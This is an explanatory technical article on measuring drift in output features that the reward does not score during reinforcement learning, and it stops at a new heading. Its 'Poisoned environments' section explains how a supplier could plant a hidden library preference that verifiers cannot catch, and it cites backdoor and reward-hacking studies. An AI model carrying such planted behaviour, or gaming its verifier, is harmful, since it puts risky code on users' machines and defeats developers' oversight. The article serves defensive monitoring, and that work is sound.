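# Monitoring drift in unrewarded output features such as imports and style during training

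## What are unrewarded features, and why watch them during training?

An unrewarded feature is a measurable property of a language model's output that the reward was not designed to score, such as which library a program imports, which server an agent contacts or how long a reply is. The term applies to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score (the reward) for each attempt and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Unrewarded features can change too, and the standard training charts record very little about them. Monitoring for drift means measuring these features at intervals during training and comparing the results with those from the start.

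### One step of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's output. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method.

A step begins with a task, say a request for a function that totals a shop's sales by month. The model produces several complete attempts, perhaps eight. Each attempt is a rollout, and it includes any tool calls the model makes on the way, such as running code or searching files. A verifier then scores every rollout. For code it runs a set of tests, for mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and the score is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The tasks, the tools and the verifier together make up an environment. (Usage varies in the industry. Barber and Denain, who interviewed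 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, found the line between "environment" and "task" fuzzy.)

Next comes a comparison within the group. Each rollout gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the average rollout for the same task. In the most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

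$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread.

Suppose six of the eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task at that step. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

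The update then changes the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page of an open-source training tool, gives a formula for this step in which every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage. A line that imports a library therefore gets as much credit for a passed test as the line that does the arithmetic. After some number of steps, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and training continues.

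### Features, rates and drift

A feature is a function $f(x, y)$ of a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. For an import, $f$ equals 1 if the program in $y$ loads the library in question and 0 if it does not. The rate of the feature at checkpoint $t$ in environment $e$ is its average over the $n$ rollouts that this checkpoint produces there:

$$p(t, e) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i, y_i)$$

The sum estimates the rate, and the estimate improves as $n$ grows. For a feature with many possible values, such as reply length, the developer keeps the whole distribution, not just the average.

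Drift is the difference between this rate and the rate at a frozen reference, a fixed earlier checkpoint whose feature rates the developer has recorded:

$$d(t, e) = p(t, e) - p_{\text{ref}}(e)$$

The reference has to stay fixed. If the developer compared each checkpoint only with the one before it, a slow rise would be split into steps too small to notice. The tasks should stay the same too, because a new mix of tasks can shift the share of imports even if the model has not changed. A developer may change the mix during a run. For example, one person whom Barber and Denain interviewed suggested that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time and move on to harder ones.

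The running example is an invented coding environment with tasks that the model can solve using either of two libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that a program loads with an import line. One library is common and the other rare, but correct solutions using either pass every test. At the frozen reference, 0.1% of the model's solutions import the rare library, or 10 in every 10,000. At a later checkpoint, 0.3% do, or 30 in every 10,000.

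Real models have strong habits of this kind. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that did not name the library used in the known solution. The models used NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose known solution did not use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which probably inflates the count, although the preferences stayed similar when the researchers reworded that instruction.

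Such choices can matter even when the code works. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working model-written program that pins a release of a cryptography library. The release installs without an error but has seven publicly catalogued security flaws. Across ten models and 1,000 programming tasks, 37% to 56% of the tasks where a model specified library versions included at least one version with a known flaw.

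### Why reward and accuracy stay flat

Let $q_A$ be the probability that a solution with the common library passes and $q_B$ the same for the rare one. If a share $p$ of solutions use the rare library, the average reward is

$$\bar{r} = (1 - p)\,q_A + p\,q_B$$

When the two pass rates are equal, $p$ has no effect, so the rare library could go from 0.1% of solutions to all of them without changing the average reward. Accuracy and test results would not change either, since for code they are the same quantity as the average reward.

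This holds in practice even if the pass rates differ slightly. Suppose solutions with the common library pass 60% of the time and solutions with the rare one pass 50% of the time. The rise in the rare library's share from 0.1% to 0.3% then lowers the average reward from 0.5999 to 0.5997. Over 10,000 independent solutions, chance moves the average by about 0.005, roughly 25 times as much.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described the general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They found that such models could behave quite differently in use, even when they differed only in the random seed. A lab researcher made the same point about code, telling Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the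 unit tests and some are nicer than others.

The other default charts are not much help. Hugging Face says its trainer logs the average and spread of the reward, the average, shortest and longest output, the share of outputs cut off at the length limit, the share of groups in which every reward is the same, the entropy (roughly, how unsure the model is about each next token), and some statistics about the size of the updates. Length is the only unrewarded feature on this list, which does not include imports, network calls or cited sources.

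The trainer can also log the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, but only if the developer turns on a penalty that is off by default. Even then, the change in the example would barely raise the logged value. A move from 0.1% to 0.3% in a yes-or-no choice adds about 0.0013 nats (the unit of KL divergence) per solution, which averages to about three millionths of a nat per token over a 400-token program.

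Drift in unrewarded features is different from reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker wrongly rewarded outputs containing the word "python", and true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A second, independent check of the answers exposes this kind of failure. In the two-library example, the code is correct, and a perfect verifier would give the same scores.

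### Poisoned environments

This kind of gap is usually harmless, but it becomes a security problem if someone wants the untested choice to come out a particular way. A poisoned environment is one that someone has altered so that training on it teaches the model a behavior the developer does not want.

Many developers train on environments they did not build. Barber and Denain describe a market in which specialized startups, data vendors and software companies supply environments, alongside the labs' own teams. Suppliers often sell an environment and its tasks together, and each task comes with a verifier, the program that grades it. So anyone able to tamper with an environment may also have written its verifier.

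Even a verifier that scores correctly doesn't protect against poisoning that changes which of two working libraries a model imports. The score depends only on test results, so any two passing solutions get the same score whatever they import. Adding tests would catch more wrong programs, but these two solutions would still score the same. To catch the change, a check would have to read the import line, and someone would have to think of imports beforehand to write that check.

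Several experiments show that tampering of this general type can work while the usual measures look healthy:

- Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, use the term "environment poisoning" for tampered web pages and tool outputs that corrupt the demonstrations from which an agent later learns. Across the kinds of poisoning they tried, a small number of bad demonstrations was enough to make agents leak confidential user data more than 80% of the time when a trigger appeared, and the agents still did well on their ordinary tasks.
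- Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a behavior during reinforcement learning with the verifier unmodified and less than 2% of the training data poisoned. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.
- Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, worked with game-playing and robotic agents instead of language models, and showed that the supplier of a training simulator can plant a behavior without altering or even seeing the rewards.

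The first of these is about learning from demonstrations, which is a different stage of training, and none of the three involved planting a preference for a library. The two-library poison is therefore an extrapolation, but it seems fairly safe because preferring one working library over another doesn't lower the model's reward.

The possibility of a planted behavior is another reason to care about a number as small as 0.3%. A developer would see that average if the model imported the rare library in three of every thousand solutions on all kinds of prompts, but also if it imported the library every time on one unusual kind of request that makes up 0.2% of the tasks and kept to the old rate of 0.1% on all other tasks.

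### Three possible causes

A rise in a feature's rate can come from useful learning. For example, the model may have learned to use the rare library on tasks that involve time zones because it makes fewer mistakes with it there. Even a change that looks bad at first can come from useful learning. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares a coding agent before and after reinforcement learning on the same 100 software tasks, with three attempts at each. Failed tool calls rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per attempt, mostly because the agent made more calls overall. The share of calls that failed rose only from 31.6% to 35.8%. A judge preferred the trained agent's work in 25 of 30 paired comparisons, and the analysis concludes that the agent was exploring legitimately. Thirty pairs from one training run is thin evidence, but it is the right kind because it concerns what the extra calls were for.

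The rise can also be an unintended side effect. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) studies models rewarded only for correct final answers. During training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. The trained models consistently exceeded the researchers' estimate of a reasonable upper limit on the calls needed for a correct answer.

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained the same model on school mathematics with a reward that required the answer in a box, then asked for a different format. Before training, 95% of responses complied with that request. In four of five training runs the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and in the fifth, which differed only in its random seed, it rose by 2.5. An evaluation using only prompts for boxed answers would have missed these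 changes. Side effects can also develop slowly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that "crept in subtly", whereas other faults show up as a failing evaluation.

The remaining possibility is that somebody planted the behavior deliberately. It may come from a different environment than the one where it appears, or from outside reinforcement learning. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), a behavior from an earlier training stage grew during clean reinforcement learning while task accuracy improved.

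### What a developer gets from watching

Unrewarded features are convenient to count during training because the model already produces many rollouts, and the developer can label each one with its checkpoint and environment with little extra work. If the share of rare imports rises in one environment between two checkpoints, the developer knows which few dozen solutions to read and which supplier's files to inspect, and can still go back to the earlier checkpoint. After release, the developer has only the final rate, which applies across all users. At 0.3%, that is 3,000 programs in every million generated.

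The log can warn the developer and show where to look, but it cannot prove intent. The rate could be 0.3% because the model learned something about time zones, picked up a habit by chance or absorbed a preference that a supplier planted. Counting the same feature more times won't distinguish between these explanations. The developer needs other evidence, such as what the rare library does, what the altered solutions have in common, or the results of a control run that repeats the training without the suspected environment.

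## How can a feature drift when no reward targets it?

Reinforcement learning gives credit to whole outputs, so a feature becomes more common when outputs that have it score better, on average, than other outputs for the same task, even if the feature isn't the reason. Features can also drift without such a difference in scores, because of how the loss formula weighs tokens, because all environments train the same weights, or because developers reuse a model's outputs as training data.

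### From advantages to feature rates

In an idealized update, the probability of an output $y$ for a prompt $x$ changes by a factor that depends on the output's advantage:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta A(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) uses the same form, token by token, to analyze GRPO.

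The new rate of a feature $f$ is its average under the new probabilities. For a small $\eta$, the factor $e^{\eta A}$ is about $1 + \eta A$, and because the advantages for a prompt average to zero, $Z(x)$ is about 1. The rate therefore changes by

$$\Delta p \approx \eta \,\mathrm{Cov}(f, A)$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with the feature tend to have above-average advantages and negative if they tend to have below-average ones. It is calculated across outputs for the same prompt and then averaged over prompts, because an advantage measures a rollout only against others for the same task. If the model uses a library mostly on easy tasks, the ease of those tasks therefore doesn't raise the library's covariance.

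For a yes/no feature, let $g$ be the mean advantage of outputs with the feature minus the mean advantage of outputs without it. The covariance is then $p(1-p)\,g$, so a rare feature moves slowly at first however large the gap is. Its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, move at a steady pace instead. A small change $\Delta p$ shifts the log-odds by $\Delta p / (p(1-p))$, which gives

$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \eta\, g$$

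Suppose that 2% of a model's solutions have some feature, the gap is 0.51 and $\eta$ is 0.1. On tasks that the model solves about half the time, a gap of 0.51 means that solutions with the feature pass about 25 percentage points more often. Each step adds $0.1 \times 0.51 = 0.051$ to the feature's log-odds, which start at $\ln(0.02/0.98) = -3.89$. A rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the feature reaches half of all solutions after $3.89 / 0.051 \approx 76$ steps if the gap stays constant.

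| Step | Rate of the feature | Rise at the next step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 5.4% | 0.3 |
| 40 | 13.6% | 0.6 |
| 60 | 30.3% | 1.1 |
| 76 | 49.6% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 77.0% | 0.9 |

The log-odds version applies to each prompt separately. If the prompts differ a lot, the rate for a whole environment follows it only roughly. The gap tends to shrink as the model improves, because when every rollout in a group passes, their advantages are all zero.

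Much smaller gaps are enough to explain the two-library example. Going from 0.1% to 0.3% raises the log-odds by 1.10. Over 1,000 steps with the same $\eta$, that takes a gap of only 0.011, or a pass rate about half a percentage point higher for the rare library. A developer could measure the drift without being able to detect the difference in pass rate that causes it. At 0.3%, a sample of 10,000 solutions contains about 30 that use the rare library, and chance alone moves the pass rate of 30 solutions by around 9 points.

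If the two libraries pass equally often, the gap is zero and the relation predicts no drift on average. Chance can still cause some drift, since a few solutions using the rarer library may land in groups where the others fail. Someone who builds a poisoned environment can also widen the gap on purpose.

### How well the relation holds up

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that this relation is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The paper's version replaces $e^{\eta A}$ with the actual ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. This makes the relation exact, with no small-step approximation, for any feature that depends only on the text, such as an import.

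To test it, they trained a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the answers, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, with three runs per setting, and used 512 fixed questions to measure how much wrong hints shifted the model's answers toward the suggested ones.

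With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the pull ended near zero. With hints that were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. This is probably because copying a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so responses that agreed with the hint passed more often early in training. The covariances summed over all 100 updates matched the measured change to within 0.016 in every setting. But the other four runs didn't end up following wrong hints as often, so a developer can't predict where a particular run will end just from knowing that a feature correlates with reward.

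The same paper follows 15 internal features of a larger model over 20 updates on school mathematics. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally rose, and negatively correlated ones generally fell. Both leveled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. So the worked example, which uses a constant gap, is probably too simple for many real features.

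The experiment with a faulty checker that Gupta and Joshi review also supports this. The checker wrongly rewarded certain trigger words, and the damage to accuracy from each trigger tracked its mean advantage multiplied by how often it appeared at the start. $p(1-p)\,g$ reduces to this product when $p$ is small. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Soubki and colleagues present their equation as a way to account for past changes, and forecasting is harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried forecasting in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, where a learned reward model scores replies instead of a verifier. They edited the reward model to score headers, lists and other formatting higher or lower. They computed each feature's covariance with the change in reward on samples from the current model, and fixed all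 forecasts before the 54 training runs.

The forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes whose predicted sign was the same for every starting model, and they explained 82% of the change in formatting and length after 200 steps. (This excludes two of the eight edits, which were followed by runaway length.) The edits did not target length, but it changed too because replies with more formatting were also longer. The covariance explained 84% of the change in length, whereas a forecast based on the values of the edited features explained 7%. The fitted coefficients are roughly 0.2 per step, which suggests that the $\eta$ of 0.1 in the worked example is a reasonable order of magnitude, at least for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way.

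Wang and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point, didn't slow the initial drift and only limited how far it eventually went. They also used the covariance to rank the edits by how much they would change the excess of the model's reward over a better measure of quality. The ranking was nearly perfect over steps 20 to 30 (a rank correlation of 0.94) but had largely reversed by steps 160 to 200 (−0.77). The covariance changes as the model changes, so it is worth recomputing at later checkpoints.

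The relation is least reliable when someone plugs in advantages and assumes an idealized optimizer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares similar covariance formulas for entropy with the measured changes and finds only weak correlations. It suggests this is because the formulas assume plain gradient descent, which the training runs did not use. Soubki and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the probability ratios, which requires scoring each output with both checkpoints.

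### Few token positions change

Although every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, training leaves most next-token probabilities almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, next-token probabilities differed by almost zero from the original model's at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other, which was trained with a more restrictive method.

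The differences clustered near the start of a response and, to a lesser degree, at the end. Where the probabilities changed, training mostly shifted them among tokens that were already candidates. These few positions strongly affected accuracy. When the team had the original model write the solution but inserted a small fraction of tokens from the trained one, the accuracy gains gradually returned. Inserting the original model's tokens into the trained model's solution erased the gains.

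This fits the factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance. Where the model always writes the same token, the factor is zero and training has no alternatives to select among. The choice of a library is a fork with more than one plausible continuation, and it usually comes early in a program. The experiments were on mathematics, so applying them to imports is an inference, but it would explain how an import could change while nearly every other token stayed the same.

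It also suggests that a library the model never imports won't spread through this mechanism until something else introduces it, because reinforcement learning can only select among outputs that the model samples.

### Length effects of the loss formula

Some versions of the loss create drift by themselves. In the form of GRPO that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, write out, the loss adds up a rollout's tokens and then divides by their number. Each token in rollout $i$ therefore has the weight

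$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the rollout in tokens.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, each of the two failures has an advantage of −1.73. If one failure is 200 tokens long and the other is 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.0087 in the short one and −0.0017 in the long one, so training discourages the long one's tokens only a fifth as strongly. Among the passing rollouts, training reinforces each token more strongly in the short ones. This tends to make wrong answers longer and correct answers shorter, even though the verifier does not measure length.

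The same division can move an import when the pass rates are equal. Suppose that solutions with either library pass half the time, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. Solutions with the common library are always 400 tokens long. Solutions with the rare one are 200 tokens long when they pass and 600 when they fail, perhaps because the model keeps adding code when it gets stuck. The average length is the same. The average weight on the common library's import line is zero, but on the rare library's it is

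$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{200} - \frac{1}{600}\right) \approx +0.0017$$

So the rare import becomes more likely even though it has no advantage in pass rate or average length. For a choice made in one place, such as an import, drift under this loss depends on the covariance of $f$ with $A/|o|$.

Not every training tool divides by length. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation. A developer who sees length drifting should check which version the run used before looking for a more unusual cause.

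### Drift under random rewards

If a verifier assigned rewards by coin toss, features would correlate with the advantage only by chance, and the covariance relation would predict no systematic drift. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often writes Python while solving mathematics problems, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterward, even with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones.

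The covariance relation predicts that code use will rise under correct rewards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. If that difference held within individual problems, which we can't tell from the averages, the gap in advantage would be about 0.66. With $\eta = 0.1$, code reasoning would then go from 65% to 90% in about 24 steps. Under random rewards the gap is zero, so the rise in code use there needs another explanation.

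In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this drift to clipping. GRPO stops crediting an update once it moves a token's probability past a limit, for example 0.8 or 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit, 0.72, but not the upper one, 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both. Random upward and downward pushes on the common token therefore don't cancel out, and it gains probability, which strengthens habits the model already has.

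Chen and colleagues disagree, deriving bounds on the clipping bias and arguing that it's too weak for the model to learn from. In their account, clipping lowers the entropy of the model's outputs, making them less varied, and whether this helps accuracy depends on the model. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also found gains from random rewards in other model families, including Llama, where Shao and colleagues had mostly found none.

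Others doubt that the accuracy gains reflect reasoning at all. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On freshly generated arithmetic, which the model could not have memorized, random rewards produced no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that such rewards switch the model toward retrieving stored answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question whether the starting scores in several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, are too low, which would make any later gain look larger.

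Memorization doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on logic tasks that showed no sign of leakage, provided the model could already solve many of them in repeated attempts. On one such set, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6%.

Probably the most informative experiment is in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026). They trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, on the same stored outputs with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs each, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a different set of stored outputs, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Because both checkpoints were trained on the same outputs and rewards, the difference must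 come from the starting model and can't be explained by the training data or the loss alone.

Most of this dispute concerns accuracy. The rise in code reasoning is a simpler observation, and it shows that a feature can move by 25 points when the reward carries no information about it. If either clipping or falling entropy is responsible, the effect should favor habits that are already common. It should make a rare import rarer, so it would be a poor explanation for one going from 0.1% to 0.3%. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a control, and they could also be a control for monitoring unrewarded features.

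### Learning in one environment, drift in another

The covariance relation treats each prompt separately, but a model has a single set of weights, so an update for one environment can change its behavior in all of them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python. The reward checked only the final answer.

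In each run, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. One cue was a tag resembling a reference to a web index, placed before every factual question. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that was not part of the training data, the model searched in 0.9% of cases without the web-index tag and 40.1% with it, while accuracy differed by only 1.4 points. Two other cues that suggested searching or retrieval raised searches by 9.5 and 20.1 points. A model trained without any cue showed differences of less than 2 points. Accuracy was less stable with one cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags. It was 81.6% with that cue and 93.4% without it.

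In the reverse experiment, cues suggesting programming appeared on the mathematics problems, but they did not meaningfully increase Python calls on the factual test questions. The model had improved steadily on factual questions, from about 45% to 75% in validation, but had made little progress on the harder mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue attaches to a tool only once the model has learned to use the tool well. This makes sense in terms of covariance, because if calling Python barely improves the score, training does little to link the cue to Python calls.

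The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues on factual questions raised searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. And the cue had to be strongly associated with search questions in the training data. With the answer-tag cue, searches on the harder mathematics problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of cued examples were search questions, but did not change when 70% were.

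Yang and colleagues removed the drift by penalizing unnecessary tool calls. A second language model judged each call, and the reward dropped by 0.5 for every one it judged unnecessary. The effect of the cues fell to between 0 and 0.3 points, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. This method works only for a feature that somebody has already thought of, and it turns an unrewarded feature into a rewarded one.

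The runs were short, at 30 steps, and used one random seed each, so the exact effect sizes and the threshold near 80% may not carry over to other setups. The main effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since all three search-related cues produced it on both sets of mathematics problems.

### OpenAI's goblins

A case at OpenAI combined several of these routes in publicly used models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

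The creatures became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

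The system prompt could explain part of this concentration, but not why the habit was growing from model to model. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

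This comparison essentially measures the sign of $g$. It tests whether, on the same task, outputs with the feature have a higher advantage than outputs without it. Nobody had meant to reward goblins, but the reward favored a playful style, and playful outputs contained creature metaphors, among other things.

This reward does not directly explain the goblins in responses without the Nerdy prompt, where it did not apply. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared over training, with and without the prompt, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. For a rare word, an equal proportional rise amounts to an equal shift in log-odds, so the update seems to have affected both settings about equally, though their starting rates were very different. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The evidence is suggestive, but OpenAI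 doesn't report a control run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a stronger test.

The words also spread through the reuse of the model's outputs. The Nerdy reward made them appear in more rollouts, and some of those rollouts went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate examples. Fine-tuning doesn't compare rollouts, so the model learns to reproduce whatever the examples contain, including tics. It also changes far more token positions than reinforcement learning does, according to *Sparse but Critical*. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs were common too, but most of their appearances were legitimate, which a simple count of animal words would not have shown.

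OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures, and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to limit these mentions.

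## Which features are worth logging, and how are they measured?

OpenAI counted "goblin" because a researcher happened to notice the word. To avoid depending on luck, a developer has to choose some features before training starts, so that the frozen reference has a rate for each. Almost any property of an output can be counted, but each extra feature takes work to extract and adds another chart that can raise a false alarm.

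### Five tests for a feature

- How much harm would a shift cause? A new import can put a stranger's code on a user's machine, which an extra bullet point can't do.
- How much freedom does the verifier leave? If the tests pass with only one library, the reward already controls the choice, and any change will show up in accuracy.
- Does the feature have a known base rate? A count of 30 in 10,000 means little unless the developer knows that the reference model produced 10.
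- Is extraction cheap and repeatable? The same output should get the same value every time, at a cost low enough to cover every rollout.
- How hard is the feature to disguise? Anyone who wants models to install a package needs its name to appear somewhere, whereas a change of tone can come through in endless different words.

| Features | Harm if they shift | Freedom left by the verifier | Base rate | Extraction | Disguise |
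|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports and dependencies | High | Large where several libraries work | Easy to measure, zero for most packages | Cheap and nearly exact | Fairly hard |
| Network calls and shell commands | High | Large if tests read only the final files | Near zero in a closed sandbox | Cheap, from system records | Hard if the agent can't edit the records |
| Coding idioms | Low to high | Large | Varies by task | Cheap, but one rule per idiom | Easy |
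| Recommended products and sources | Medium to high | Large if only the final answer counts | Varies by topic | Needs lists of names and aliases | Moderate |
| Length and formatting | Low | Nearly complete | Known from every rollout | Trivial | Easy |
| Vocabulary | Usually low | Nearly complete | Noisy for rare words | Trivial | Easy |

These ratings are rough and depend on the environment. For example, outside connections are routine in a web-browsing environment, so their base rate there is far from zero.

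Imports and network activity do well on most of the tests, and a developer should probably log them wherever the model writes or runs code. Length and vocabulary do badly on the test for harm, but logging them takes almost no resources, and length helps explain other changes because longer outputs tend to contain more of the other features. I expect most of the wasted effort to go into coding idioms, so it makes sense to start with a few that affect security.

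### Imports and dependencies

The obvious way to find imports is to search the text, but a search for `requests`, a popular Python package for web calls, also finds a comment about customer requests. A parser avoids this by turning the program into a syntax tree, in which each import statement is a node of its own type. Comments and quoted text can't pass for imports there. For a coding environment, the extraction could go as follows:

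1. Parse the files as they stand at the end of the rollout, and record any that fail to parse.
2. Collect the import nodes and reduce each to its top-level package, so that `matplotlib.pyplot` becomes `matplotlib`.
3. Drop imports of the project's own files, and separate the language's standard library from external packages.
4. Translate import names into package names where they differ. In Python, `yaml` comes from a package called PyYAML.
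5. Read the dependency files, such as `requirements.txt`, for newly added packages and their versions.
6. Flag every package that never appeared in the frozen reference's outputs.

Published studies often use text patterns instead of a parser. Twist and Zhang did so in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) because they had only the changed lines of each file, and a parser can't build a syntax tree from fragments. They checked the patterns by hand on 100 sets of changes per language. A developer running a training environment has the complete files and can use a parser.

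Two of their other choices are worth copying. They counted only imports the agent added, since those already in a file don't reflect its preferences, and they skipped lock files, which list many indirect dependencies. They dropped Rust because they couldn't tell a project's internal packages from external ones.

A syntax tree doesn't show the name of a library if the program works out that name while running. The sandbox (the isolated machine on which the rollout runs) can fill part of this gap by recording which packages the program installed and loaded.

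A package the model has never used before means more if the model normally uses few packages. Twist and colleagues found that each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries across 525 Python tasks. Pandas, a package for tabular data, appeared in 58% of tasks, while Polars, a newer package with similar functions, didn't appear at all. A single import of Polars would therefore stand out. The models also tended to use NumPy where the known solution didn't, which shows that a high base rate needn't reflect what the tasks require.

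These figures are a dated baseline, since the eight models came out between 2022 and 2024. Agents working in real projects use far more packages. Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 proposed code changes from five coding agents and found 3,988 distinct external packages, 948 of them in Python. They suggest that project context and autonomy encourage broader choices. I think much of the difference may come from the 1,832 repositories, which already use different packages. Either way, a never-seen flag would go off constantly in such an environment, so it is more useful if the developer ranks the new packages by how many separate tasks they appear in. Only 1.3% of the changes added a dependency to the project's own list, so flagging those additions would produce fewer alerts than flagging imports.

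An import log also needs a value for "no library", because newer Claude models more often write custom code instead of using a named tool. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* compares five Claude models on the same requests to add features such as caching or payments. Custom code rose from 11% of choices with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5, and from 0% to 57% for caching. Without the extra value, the log would show Redis, a common caching tool, becoming rarer but not what replaced it. Amplifying sells benchmarks to software vendors, so its results call for some caution, but Opus 4.8, whose training data ends at the same date as Fable 5's, came within a point of Fable 5's result.

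Published rates like these mainly help a developer to guess the order of magnitude, and they can't replace the frozen reference.

### Network calls and the ROME case

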